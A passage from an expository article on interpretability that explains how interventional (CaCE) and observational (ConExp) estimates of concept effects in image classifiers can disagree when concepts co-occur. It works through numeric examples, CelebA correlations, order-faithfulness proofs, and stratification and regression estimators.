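# Interventional and observational estimates of concept effects in image classifiers

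## What a concept effect is and the two ways to estimate it

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. A concept is a property of an image that a person can name and label, such as a car in the street, eyeglasses on a face, or night-time. The effect of a concept is the amount by which the classifier's output changes when the concept changes. Researchers estimate it in two ways. For an interventional estimate, they deliberately set the concept by editing, rendering or generating images, and measure the output. For an observational estimate, they sort unaltered images by their concept labels and compare the outputs. The two estimates can disagree enough to rank the same concepts differently, usually because concepts tend to appear together in photographs.

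Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, illustrate the problem with an imagined training set in which the presence of a car and the presence of a bicycle have a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means the two are always present or absent together. This correlation doesn't show whether a network trained on the images to recognise bicycles uses the cars. The network may have learned only what a bicycle looks like, in which case editing the cars out of the bicycle photographs would barely change its bicycle score. It may also have learned that a car is good evidence of a bicycle. Both networks would give high bicycle scores to photographs with cars in them, because most of those photographs also contain bicycles.

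Real classifiers sometimes rely on neighbouring objects. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) removed objects from photographs one at a time and filled the holes with plausible background. On one picture of a desk, a keyboard classifier gave a raw score of 4.67 with only the keyboard removed, but 1.99 with only the monitors removed. Across 80 kinds of object, in about 34% of cases, removing the object a classifier was meant to detect left its score higher than removing some other object did. For computer mice the figure was over 90%, although the mouse classifier did well on a standard test of accuracy (an average precision of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). Good test results therefore don't show that a classifier responds to the object in its label.

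### Outputs, labels and the scope of the question

Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, write a classifier as a function that returns one score for each class, so a concept has a separate effect on each score. If there are only two classes and the scores are probabilities, a concept raises one score by as much as it lowers the other, so one number describes both effects. Its sign depends on which class the researcher reports.

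Yeh and colleagues also explain why concept effects are useful. Older methods assign an importance to each pixel, which shows where in a particular picture the classifier is sensitive, but a person still has to guess what about that region mattered. A concept effect doesn't require this guess, provided that someone has labelled the concept. The label is normally a 1 or a 0 for each image, and it records somebody's judgement of how the image looks. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues state that "age" or "gender" in a face dataset means a casual observer's report of outward appearance, since a machine that receives only a picture has no access to the inner facts about a person.

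A question is local if it concerns one image and global if it concerns a whole class or dataset. The two keyboard scores are local results, and the 34% is a global one. Confounding, in which the effect of other image content that occurs with a concept is attributed to the concept, is mainly a problem for global questions. For a single image, the pixels completely determine the output, and there is nothing to average. A global answer summarises many images that differ in many ways besides the concept, and some of those differences are correlated with it. A global average can also hide opposing effects. If eyeglasses raise a score on half of the faces and lower it equally on the rest, their average effect is zero.

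### The causal picture

To say exactly what "using the cars" means, Goyal and colleagues start from how a photograph comes about. A street holds certain objects, at a certain hour and in a certain light, and a camera turns all of this into pixels. The concepts are causes of the image. A structural causal model, which is a set of equations stating how each variable arises from its causes and from random noise, puts this formally:

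$$(C_0, C_1, \dots, C_k) = h(\epsilon_C), \qquad I = g(C_0, C_1, \dots, C_k, \epsilon_I)$$

Each $C$ is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is absent, $I$ is the image, and the two $\epsilon$ terms are independent noise. The function $h$ represents whatever makes concepts occur together, such as cars and bicycles both being found on streets. The function $g$ turns concepts into pixels, and its noise term represents everything in the image that the concepts don't determine. The classifier $f$ takes only $I$ as input.

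A concept can therefore affect the output only through the pixels. Anyone with access to the classifier can compute its output for any image. But nobody fully understands $g$, the process that turns the contents of a street into a photograph, so nobody can say for certain what a given photograph would have looked like without the car.

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) cautions that the prediction and the thing predicted are different variables. Pixels cause the prediction "bicycle", but they do not cause the bicycle. A concept effect is a fact about the classifier, even if the classifier is wrong most of the time.

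### CaCE and the conditional difference

Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect, or CaCE, of a concept $C_0$ on a classifier $f$ as

$$\text{CaCE}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. Medical statisticians know the same quantity as the average treatment effect. The symbol $do(\cdot)$ is the do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for the act of setting a variable to a value. In the model above, $do(C_0 = 1)$ leaves $h$ to produce all the concepts as usual, then overwrites $C_0$ with 1, and only then lets $g$ make the image. The other concepts keep the values they already had.

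The observational counterpart drops the do-operator. Goyal and colleagues call it ConExp, for conditional expectation; it is the conditional difference

$$\text{ConExp}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C_0 = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C_0 = 0]$$

The simplest observational estimate of a concept effect is the classifier's average output on images that have the concept minus its average output on images that lack it. Computing it requires only the classifier and a labelled collection of images. More careful observational estimates also hold other labelled attributes fixed.

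Conditioning on $C_0 = 1$ selects the photographs that contain a car, which also brings in everything that tends to accompany cars. The intervention $do(C_0 = 1)$ sets the car to present in every photograph, so its presence no longer depends on whatever normally determines it.

Suppose, for example, that half of a collection's photographs contain a car, and that a bicycle appears in 90% of those and 10% of the others. This gives the correlation of 0.8. Suppose also that the classifier's bicycle score is 0.9 when there is a bicycle and 0.1 when there isn't, whatever else is in the picture. The average score is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ on photographs with cars and $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$ on photographs without them. ConExp for the car is the difference, 0.64, which is a large effect. CaCE is zero, because adding or removing a car never changes whether a bicycle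 is there. The two estimates would agree if a coin toss had decided which photographs got a car, regardless of their other contents.

CaCE depends on how the images are generated, which the subscript $g$ in the formula denotes. Goyal and colleagues allow $g$ to be the natural process that produces street photographs, or a controlled one in which a researcher pastes the same cut-out car onto existing pictures. These processes can give different values for the same classifier, and both can be correct. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay fixed, which fails when concepts exclude one another. For example, adding "blond hair" to a picture of a bald man also changes "bald".

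### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Between them, the two formulas use two of the three kinds of question that Pearl arranges on a "ladder of causation". Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, write out all three for an image $X$ and an attribute $A$:

| Kind of question | Notation | With moustaches as the attribute |
|---|---|---|
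| Association | $P(X \mid A=a)$ | What do the faces with moustaches in the collection look like? |
| Intervention | $P(X \mid do(A=a))$ | What would faces look like if someone gave them moustaches regardless of who they were? |
| Counterfactual | $P(X_{A=a} \mid A=a', X=x')$ | What would this clean-shaven face look like with a moustache? |

The faces that answer the first question are nearly all men. Those that answer the second include women with moustaches, and Dash and colleagues cite an image generator that makes such faces although its training data had hardly any. The third question concerns a given photograph, and its answer is a counterfactual image in which one concept changes but the face, pose and lighting stay the same. To produce this image, the researcher infers from the photograph the noise that must have gone into it, changes the concept, and runs the model forward again with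 the same noise.

Counterfactuals require more causal knowledge than associations or interventions. As Dash and colleagues point out, two causal models can imply the same associations and the same results for every intervention, yet imply different counterfactual versions of a particular image. CaCE requires only interventional knowledge, since it compares two averages. In practice, researchers often compute it from counterfactual pairs, because the difference between two averages equals the average of the differences, and a pair of images that differ in one concept is easy to inspect.

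The word "counterfactual" has a second use in research on explaining classifiers, and the two are easy to confuse. A counterfactual explanation, in the sense that Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, give to it, is the smallest change to an image that moves the classifier to a different decision. The search minimises a sum of two terms,

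$$\lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{pred}(f(x'), y') + D(x', \hat{x})$$

where the first term measures how far the new image $x'$ is from getting the desired decision $y'$, the second measures its distance from the original $\hat{x}$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Nothing in the sum mentions a concept. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), any image at all that changes the classification qualifies in principle, and closeness to the original decides how good it is. Taken literally, the recipe often yields an adversarial example, a faint pattern of noise that flips the decision while a person sees no change. Oueslati and colleagues therefore require the new image to be plausible as well.

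A counterfactual image is made by changing a chosen concept, and the classifier's output may then change a lot, a little or not at all. This differs from a counterfactual explanation, which is found by choosing an output and searching for any change to the image that produces it. Because the search stops only when it reaches the chosen output, it can never show that cars have no effect on the bicycle score. Bjøru and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling such results "contrastive" explanations and keeping "counterfactual" for the causal sense, which is the one relevant to concept effects.

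### CelebA and its correlations

Much of the experimental work on concept effects uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that Liu and colleagues built for *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). It holds 202,599 images of 10,177 people, each labelled with 40 true-or-false attributes such as Eyeglasses, Gray Hair, Smiling and Male. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) notes that the dataset's creators wrote only that a professional labelling company had supplied the labels. The Male label records an annotator's impression of a face rather than the person's own gender identity.

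The CelebA attributes are correlated, some of them strongly. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.80 between Heavy Makeup and Wearing Lipstick over the full dataset, almost the figure in the imagined case of the cars and bicycles. The correlation is −0.79 between Wearing Lipstick and Male, and 0.68 between Smiling and High Cheekbones. Other pairs are more weakly correlated. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), a study of how to erase concepts from a network's internal representations, reports absolute correlations of 0.31 between Blond Hair and Male and 0.21 between Eyeglasses and Male. Goyal and colleagues chose hair colour and eyeglasses as the concepts for a classifier that sorts these faces into men and women.

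A correlation in such a table does not reveal its cause. In CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of the set, Male and Young correlate at −0.33. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) attributes this to how the dataset was assembled, since being male does not make a person older. Smiling and high cheekbones, by contrast, are causally linked, because a smile lifts the cheeks. Whatever the cause of the correlation, an observational comparison of smiling and unsmiling faces mixes the effect of cheekbones with the effect of smiling.

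### What depends on the choice

An auditor with an ordinary photograph collection can report that a face analysis system's accuracy differs between female and male faces in that collection. To report that gender affects the accuracy, the auditor has to vary attributes one at a time, according to *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023). Balakrishnan and colleagues give two reasons for measuring bias, and both call for claims about effects. One is to judge fairness, by asking whether two job applicants who differed only in gender or ethnicity would get predictably different results. The other is to repair the system, for which engineers need to know which images to add to the training data.

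Their example is the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of politicians from six national parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa. Three commercial systems that guess gender from a face made significantly more errors on its dark-skinned women than on any other group. But hair length is correlated with skin colour in the benchmark, where almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair, so a comparison by skin colour is partly a comparison by hair length. If short hair causes the errors, an auditor who reports a skin-colour bias has named the wrong attribute, and engineers should collect pictures of short-haired women of every skin colour rather than just more pictures of dark-skinned women.

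The observational estimate still has some value even then. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that it gives useful information about who is affected by errors in the tested population, and the women a system misclassifies are affected whatever the cause. But they call extending the estimate to other populations hit-or-miss. If the error rate depends on hair length, it will still depend on it elsewhere, but the gap between skin colours will widen or shrink with local hairstyles.

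## Why correlated attributes can change the ranking

Hair length distorts a comparison by skin colour only if the classifier responds to hair length and hair length also differs between the groups. For a classifier that adds up the effects of the concepts in an image, the distortion is the product of those two quantities. Suppose that each concept $C_j$ adds a fixed amount $b_j$ to the output whenever it is present, on average over everything else in the image:

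$$\mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C_1, \dots, C_m] = a + \sum_j b_j C_j$$

Suppose also, as in the causal model of Goyal and colleagues, that the rest of the image varies independently of the concepts. Changing $C_k$ from 0 to 1 while the other concepts stay as they were raises the output by $b_k$, so CaCE is $b_k$. For ConExp, the average output is $a + b_k + \sum_{j \neq k} b_j P(C_j=1 \mid C_k=1)$ on images that have the concept, and $a + \sum_{j \neq k} b_j P(C_j=1 \mid C_k=0)$ on images that lack it. Subtracting gives

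$$\text{ConExp}(C_k, f) = b_k + \sum_{j \neq k} b_j \left[ P(C_j=1 \mid C_k=1) - P(C_j=1 \mid C_k=0) \right]$$

The sum on the right is the distortion. Each other concept adds its own effect, multiplied by the difference in how often it appears with and without $C_k$. In the bicycle example, the car's ConExp of 0.64 was all distortion. It was the bicycle's effect of 0.8 times the 0.8 difference in how often bicycles appeared with and without cars.

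Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, finds it in plots of a model's average prediction among cases that share a value of one input. If a second input depends on the first, the plot mixes their effects, as a regression does when it leaves out a correlated variable. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend the result to models that are not sums. Leaving a variable out biases an estimate only if the omission causes errors in predicting both the outcome and the treatment (here, the classifier's output and the concept) and those errors are correlated. Leaving out a concept that the classifier ignores therefore does not bias the estimate, however often that concept accompanies $C_k$.

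### Three concepts and two rankings

A hypothetical classifier responds to three concepts, A, B and C, with effects of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. Each concept is present in half of the images. A is present in 90% of the images with B and 10% of those without it, so A and B have a correlation of 0.8, about the same as heavy makeup and lipstick in CelebA. C is independent of both.

| Concept | CaCE | Distortion | ConExp |
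|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.50 |

CaCE ranks the concepts A, C, B, while ConExp ranks them A, B, C. An engineer who used ConExp and had time to investigate only two concepts would choose A and B, even though C has three times the effect of B.

The error disappears if the engineer compares images with and without B separately for images that have A and images that don't. Suppose the output is 0.05 when no concept is present. Among images with A, the average output is 0.80 with B and 0.70 without it. Among images without A, it is 0.30 with B and 0.20 without it. Both comparisons give B's true effect of 0.1. However, each relies on a small group of images, since only 50 out of 1,000 have A without B and only 50 have B without A. Separating the images by C instead would leave the estimate for B at 0.50, because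 C does not cause the distortion.

If A and B always occurred together, no such comparison would be possible. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, analyse this case with two inputs that always have the same value, 0 or 1, and a model that outputs the first. They use Shapley values, which divide a prediction among inputs by averaging what each contributes over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. The unused second input gets half of the credit if the calculation fills in unrevealed inputs from cases that match the revealed ones, but none if it draws them without regard to the revealed ones. Janzing and colleagues conclude that only drawing them without regard to the revealed inputs describes what the model does, because it corresponds to setting an input with the do-operator.

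According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional calculation evaluates a model on combinations of inputs that never occur in the data, which can give highly correlated inputs implausibly large attributions. That is a good reason to distrust the model's outputs on those combinations, but it doesn't justify attributing an effect to an input that the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues could change a model's input directly, but a concept is not an input to an image classifier, so intervening on it requires making an image in which the concept has changed.

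### When the rankings agree

If the concepts are independent, every bracket in the distortion formula is zero and ConExp equals CaCE. Even when the two measures differ, they rank two concepts in the same order as long as the concepts' distortions differ by less than their effects do. In the example, B overtakes C once 0.1 + 0.5 × (the difference in A's frequency) exceeds 0.3, which happens when the difference exceeds 0.4. If A and B had correlated at only 0.21 or 0.31, as eyeglasses and blond hair do with the Male label in CelebA, ConExp would have overstated B's effect but ranked all three concepts correctly.

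A and B kept their order relative to each other. When two concepts are equally common and correlate only with each other, the correlation shrinks the gap between them (here from 0.4 to 0.08) but cannot reverse it.

The ranking can reverse when concepts differ in frequency, and a table of correlations is not enough to tell whether it will. The bracket equals the correlation only when both concepts are equally common, and a common concept distorts the estimate for a rare one more than the reverse. Suppose B is present in 10% of images, and A is present in 90% of the images with B and 50% of the rest. Their correlation is only 0.24. A is 40 percentage points more common when B is present, but B is only 14 points more common when A is present. If the true effects are 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, ConExp gives 0.56 for A and 0.60 for B, which reverses their order.

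The distortion can also be negative. If A lowered the output by 0.5 in the original example, B's ConExp would be 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so B would appear to lower the score even though it raises it. Other measures based on correlated data can also understate an effect. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that importance scores greatly underestimate important variables when they shuffle one variable while preserving its dependence on the others, because a correlated variable can substitute for the shuffled one.

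### Interactions between concepts

Real classifiers are seldom exact sums. A smile might raise a score only on faces that also wear lipstick. To represent this for two concepts A and B, add a term $b_{AB} C_A C_B$ to the output. CaCE for A becomes $b_A + b_{AB} P(C_B=1)$, and the distortion becomes

$$b_B \left[ P(C_B=1 \mid C_A=1) - P(C_B=1 \mid C_A=0) \right] + b_{AB} \left[ P(C_B=1 \mid C_A=1) - P(C_B=1) \right]$$

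If the concepts are independent, both brackets are still zero, so ConExp and CaCE agree. But CaCE now depends on the image collection. If $b_A$ is 0.1 and $b_{AB}$ is 0.5, the effect of A is 0.35 where half of the images contain B and 0.15 where a tenth do. A third concept with a constant effect of 0.3 ranks below A in the first collection and above it in the second, although the classifier is the same and both estimates are correct in each collection. Interactions also complicate comparisons within levels of another concept, because the estimated effect now differs between levels. To recover CaCE, the researcher has to weight these estimates by each level's share of all the images.

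*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge et al., 2026) separates interaction from correlation using an artificial model whose output is $3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$. $X_2$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so raising $X_1$ by one unit adds 3 to the output in half of the cases and subtracts 3 in the rest. The average effect of $X_1$ is therefore zero, although the model depends heavily on it. $X_4$ has no interactions, but its values scatter around those of $X_3$, so an average over cases with a given $X_4$ includes part of the effect of $X_3$. Splitting the data by $X_2$ shows the two opposite effects of $X_1$, and splitting by $X_3$ removes the distortion in the estimate for $X_4$.

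Even a classifier that adds up concept effects in its raw score can show interactions between concepts in its probabilities. Networks usually convert a raw score to a probability with an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Adding 1 to a raw score of 0 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but adding 1 to a raw score of 4 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99. A concept that mostly appears on images whose probability is already near 0 or 1 will therefore rank lower by probability than by raw score.

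### Correlation in the training data and in the test data

In the distortion formula, the effects $b_j$ are properties of the trained classifier, so a correlation can change them only during training. The brackets describe the images on which researchers measure the classifier. Researchers often draw the training and measurement images from one collection, so the same correlation can affect both the effects and the brackets.

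A classifier can learn to rely on a concept because it correlates with the class in the training data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how this happens in ordinary classifiers. A network can use the correlated concept to classify most training images correctly and confidently. Those images then do little to make it learn the features that define the class, and it memorises the minority of images for which the concept predicts the wrong class. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's "availability", a measure of how readily a network learns it, rises with its correlation with the true label.

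An attribute's correlation with the label doesn't by itself determine how much a classifier relies on it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) treats reliance as depending on both how well a feature predicts the label and how available it is to the network, and cites networks that preferred the less predictive of two features. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) makes a similar distinction for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hummingbird feeders appear there only in training images of the class "hummingbird", but the correlation does harm only if a classifier learns the feeder as a feature of the class and then predicts "hummingbird" for feeders without birds. According to *UNMASK* (2026), a text classifier may also rely on only some of the attributes that correlate with the label in its training data.

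Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with red bars making up 90% of the horizontal class and 10% of the vertical class. Given enough training images, the network learned to ignore colour despite this strong correlation. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction, so the CaCE of colour was zero. On test images with the same proportions, the distortion formula still gives colour a ConExp of about 0.8, all of it due to orientation.

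Conversely, a network may learn to rely on colour, and a researcher may test it on images in which colour and orientation are independent. ConExp would then equal CaCE and reveal the reliance. Balancing the test images removes the distortion without changing the classifier. Balancing only the training images may change the classifier, and it does not remove correlations from the test set.

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) applies this reasoning to test photographs in which gender correlates with other image content. A model's outputs for one gender are a mixture, weighted by how often each kind of content appears with that gender, whether or not the effects are additive. If the other content is independent of gender, altering it while preserving its overall distribution leaves the measured gender bias roughly unchanged. If the two correlate, the same alteration can change the measured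 bias a great deal, in which case part of the original figure was due to the other content.

The choice of test images also matters for other explanation methods. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) explained the same model with two concept-labelled datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, and obtained very different lists of top concepts for the same scene classes. Since the model didn't change, its training data can't account for the difference. Correlations among concepts are only one possible cause, because the datasets also differ in their pictures and in the concepts they label.

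### Order-faithfulness

A method may misstate every effect and still rank the concepts correctly. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, call a method with correct rankings order-faithful. Their work concerns text classifiers, but the definition carries over to images. If $S(f, C)$ is the score that a method gives to concept $C$, the method is order-faithful when

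$$\mathbb{E}[S(f, C_1)] > \mathbb{E}[S(f, C_2)] \iff \text{CaCE}(C_1, f) > \text{CaCE}(C_2, f)$$

where the averages on the left run over datasets drawn from the same source. A method that doubled every effect would pass. ConExp fails in the three-concept example because it puts B above C. The comparison takes account of sign, so an effect of −0.5 ranks below one of 0.1, and a researcher who wants to rank concepts by the size of their effects has to compare absolute values instead.

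*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) turned the definition into a score by counting how often a method puts two concept changes in the right order. On the averages in the example, ConExp would order two of the three pairs correctly, for a score of 0.67.

Gat and colleagues prove that methods comparing approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful whatever process generated the data. They also prove that this guarantee doesn't extend to "non-causal" methods, which they define as any function of the inputs, the classifier's outputs and the labels for the concept in question. For any such method and every data-generating process, there is a slightly modified process, with its own classifier and pair of concepts, on which the method ranks the pair in the wrong order.

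An approximate counterfactual is an input on which the classifier's output equals its output on the true counterfactual plus an error $\epsilon$ with mean zero. The errors average out over the data, so the expected output on approximate counterfactuals equals the expected output under the do-operator. The difference between two such expected outputs is CaCE. A method whose expected score is CaCE for every concept must therefore rank the concepts as CaCE does.

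For non-causal methods, the proof constructs two situations that look the same in the data but have opposite rankings. Take a process and a classifier $f$ for which the method correctly ranks $C_1$ above $C_2$, and call the gap between their effects $d$. (If the method already ranks some pair wrongly, there is nothing left to prove.) Choose $C_1$ so that no other concept causes it. Now add a hidden concept $C_0$ that determines $C_1$. In the simplest case both are either 0 or 1, and they always match. Replace the classifier with

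$$f'(x) = f(x) + 2d \cdot \mathbf{1}[C_1 = 0] - 2d \cdot \mathbf{1}[C_0 = 0]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. On data as collected, $C_0$ and $C_1$ match, the two new terms cancel, and $f'$ gives the same outputs as $f$. The method receives the same data as before and returns the same ranking. An intervention on $C_1$ leaves $C_0$ alone, however, and the terms no longer cancel. Setting $C_1$ to 0 now adds $2d$ to the output and setting it to 1 doesn't, so the effect of $C_1$ falls by $2d$. It was $d$ above the effect of $C_2$ and is now $d$ below it.

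For example, if the effects are 0.3 and 0.1, then $d$ is 0.2 and the new effect of $C_1$ is −0.1. The hidden concept contributes 0.4, so the two still sum to the observed 0.3. In the appendix by Gat and colleagues, the two added terms have the opposite signs. As printed, they raise the effect of $C_1$ by $2d$ and don't reverse the ranking. Swapping the signs, as above, repairs the proof.

### How far the theorem reaches

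The guarantee for counterfactual methods depends on the assumption that the errors average zero. If they average $e_k$ for concept $k$, the expected estimate is $b_k + e_k$, and $e_k$ can change a ranking just as the distortion in ConExp does. Suppose an image editor, asked to add B, also adds A half of the time. The estimate for B in the three-concept example is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35, which puts B above C again. Averaging several counterfactuals for each image reduces random error but leaves $e_k$ unchanged. The error depends on the classifier as well as the image, since the same flawed edit causes no error in the estimate for a classifier that ignores A.

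A ranking can be correct even if the errors don't average zero. An error that is the same for every concept, for example, would cancel out of each comparison. Two concepts keep their order if their errors differ by less than their true effects do. *TimeSAE* (2026), which explains models of data recorded over time, offers a proof sketch that requires only that the errors be smaller than the true effects. That condition is too weak. For example, true effects of 0.5 and 0.4 with errors of −0.2 and +0.2 give estimates of 0.3 and 0.6, which reverses the order.

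The theorem shows that there is a process on which a non-causal method fails. It does not show that ConExp misranks concepts in CelebA or any other particular collection. ConExp ranks concepts correctly if they are independent of each other and of everything else in the image. But the data alone cannot guarantee a correct ranking, because the same data could have come from the modified process.

The construction is also extreme. $C_1$ never occurs without $C_0$, so the data contain no counterpart to the 50 images in 1,000 that had B without A. $f'$ also reads the concepts directly, which Gat and colleagues call oracle access. They suggest that in practice the hidden concept could alter the input before it reaches the classifier. An image classifier receives only pixels, so $C_0$ would have to leave a visible trace, such as glare on the lenses in every photograph of a person with eyeglasses.

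Matching is hard to classify as either kind of method. It pairs an image that has the concept with a real image that lacks it but agrees on other attributes, and then compares the outputs. Gat and colleagues count the matched example as an approximate counterfactual, which would make matching order-faithful for every process. But a procedure that chooses its matches from the inputs and the concept's labels uses exactly the data that define a non-causal method, so it must fail to be order-faithful for some process. Both conclusions can't hold without a further condition. The errors of matched examples average zero only if the matching accounts for every concept that would otherwise distort the comparison. For example, matching on A gives the right answer for B, but matching on C does not.

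Adjusted estimates, which hold labelled attributes fixed statistically, have the same problem. They may fall outside the formal definition of a non-causal method, because that definition allows labels only for the concept in question. But labels for other attributes help only if they include the attributes that cause the distortion. Goyal and colleagues doubt that researchers can meet this condition for photographs, because nobody can list everything that influences both a concept and the image. Researchers also cannot hold the pixels fixed, because the concept affects the classifier's output through them.

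Correlated attributes can also affect an image editor trained on the same photographs. The editor can give the classifier new images, which a comparison of collected images cannot do. But if eyeglasses and glare always appear together in the editor's training data, those data don't determine whether a request to add eyeglasses should also add glare.

The theorem therefore separates estimates whose assumptions hold from those whose assumptions fail, and either group may include matched pairs or edited images. Experiments on text fit this reading. Gat and colleagues got their best results from generated counterfactuals, but Toker and colleagues found that matching did best overall when they tested a range of methods on three datasets with known causal structure.

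Between assuming that no hidden concept matters and allowing one as powerful as $C_0$, a researcher can set a limit on how strong hidden concepts could be. Chernozhukov and colleagues derive a bound for this purpose:

$$|\text{distortion}| \le \sqrt{\frac{R^2}{1 - R^2}} \times S$$

$R^2$ is the largest share of the variation in the concept that the omitted variables could explain, and $S$ is a scale that the researcher can compute from the observed data. In the construction by Gat and colleagues, $C_0$ explains all of the variation in $C_1$, so $R^2$ is 1 and the bound is infinite. In the three-concept example, if the concepts alone determine the output, $S$ for the estimate of B is 0.42. A explains 64% of the variation in B, so the bound on the distortion is 0.57, while the actual distortion is 0.40. A researcher who had no labels for A, and who judged that hidden concepts could explain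 at most 10% of the variation in B, would get a bound of 0.14 and place the effect of B between 0.36 and 0.64, a range that excludes the true value of 0.1.

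## Estimating effects from labelled real images

With labels for A, the researcher would not need a bound. Comparing images with and without B, once among the images that have A and once among those that don't, recovered the true effect of 0.1. Statisticians call this stratification, and a group of images with the same values of the other labels is a stratum. The calculation requires only the labels and the classifier's output on each image. For a concept $C$ it returns one effect for each stratum $s$, and an average that weights each stratum by its share of the images:

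$$\hat{\tau} = \sum_s P(s) \left( \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C=1, s] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C=0, s] \right)$$

As the collection grows, this average approaches CaCE if three conditions hold. The labels must cover all image content that affects the classifier's output and is associated with the concept. Every stratum must contain images with and without the concept (the overlap condition). The labels must also be accurate. Regression, matching and weighting rely on the same assumptions, but they fail in different ways when an assumption is false.

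A researcher also has to decide whether to stratify by things that the concept changes. For example, comparing smiling and unsmiling faces with equally high cheekbones leaves out any part of the smile's effect that comes through the cheeks. The result is the direct effect, which is what CaCE measures. A researcher who wants the total effect of smiling would leave cheekbones out of the strata.

### Overlap in numbers

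Suppose a collection has 10,000 images, and attributes A and B each appear in half of them. The table shows how many images fall into each cell as the two attributes agree more often (both present or both absent). Assuming outputs within each cell have a standard deviation of 0.3, the last column gives the standard error of the estimate for B, which is the typical size of its random error.

| Agreement | A and B | A only | B only | Neither | Standard error |
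|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.006 |
| 90% | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 4,500 | 0.010 |
| 99% | 4,950 | 50 | 50 | 4,950 | 0.030 |

At 99% agreement, the comparison among images with A is between 4,950 images and 50. An effect of 0.1 would still be detectable, but a researcher could not reliably tell which of two concepts with effects of 0.10 and 0.12 had the larger effect. Matching the precision of 10,000 images with independent attributes would require about 250,000 images at this level of agreement.

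Small cells also make labelling errors more harmful. Suppose that 1% of the images have the wrong label for A, and that the true effects are again 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B. At 99% agreement, the cell labelled "A only" contains about 50 images that really have A and about 50 that have neither attribute, because 1% of the 4,950 images with neither are mislabelled as having A. The comparison within strata then adds half of A's effect to the estimate for B, giving 0.35 instead of 0.1. At 90% agreement, the same error rate gives an estimate of 0.14.

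Stratifying by many attributes leaves most strata empty. Stratifying CelebA by the 39 attributes other than the one of interest would create about 550 billion strata, more than two million for every photograph. If a stratum has no images with the attribute of interest, or none without it, the researcher can drop the stratum, but the estimate then describes only the remaining images. Merging it with a neighbouring stratum keeps the images but reintroduces some confounding.

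### Regression on all the labels

Regression needs far fewer images because it assumes that concepts add up. The researcher fits

$$f(I) \approx a + \sum_j b_j C_j$$

by least squares, and reads $b_k$ as the effect of concept $k$. For CelebA this means estimating 41 numbers. If the classifier's average output really is a sum and the labels cover everything relevant, each coefficient approaches CaCE.

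The assumption adds no information about attributes that rarely occur apart. In the 10,000-image collection, regression has the same standard errors as stratification. But regression can hide a lack of data, because it returns a coefficient even when one combination of attributes has no images. Suppose that no image has A without B, and that B adds 0.1 to the output when A is absent and 0.4 when A is present. B varies only among the images without A, so regression estimates its effect as 0.1 everywhere and attributes the extra 0.3 to A. A stratified analysis would have shown that B's effect can't be estimated when A is present.

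Even with good overlap, regression can misestimate CaCE when a concept's effect depends on another concept. Suppose that A appears in half of the images, that B appears in 50% of those with A and 10% of the rest, and that B raises the output by 0.4 when A is present and has no effect otherwise. The CaCE for B is 0.2. Least squares gives more weight to strata in which B is more evenly split, since those are more informative about its effect, so it estimates 0.29. Adding an interaction term for A and B and averaging the fitted effect over all images corrects this, but the researcher has to know which interactions to add.

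### Matching similar photographs

Matching images that have the same labels and averaging the differences in output amounts to stratification. Matching is more useful when the paired images are also similar in unlabelled ways.

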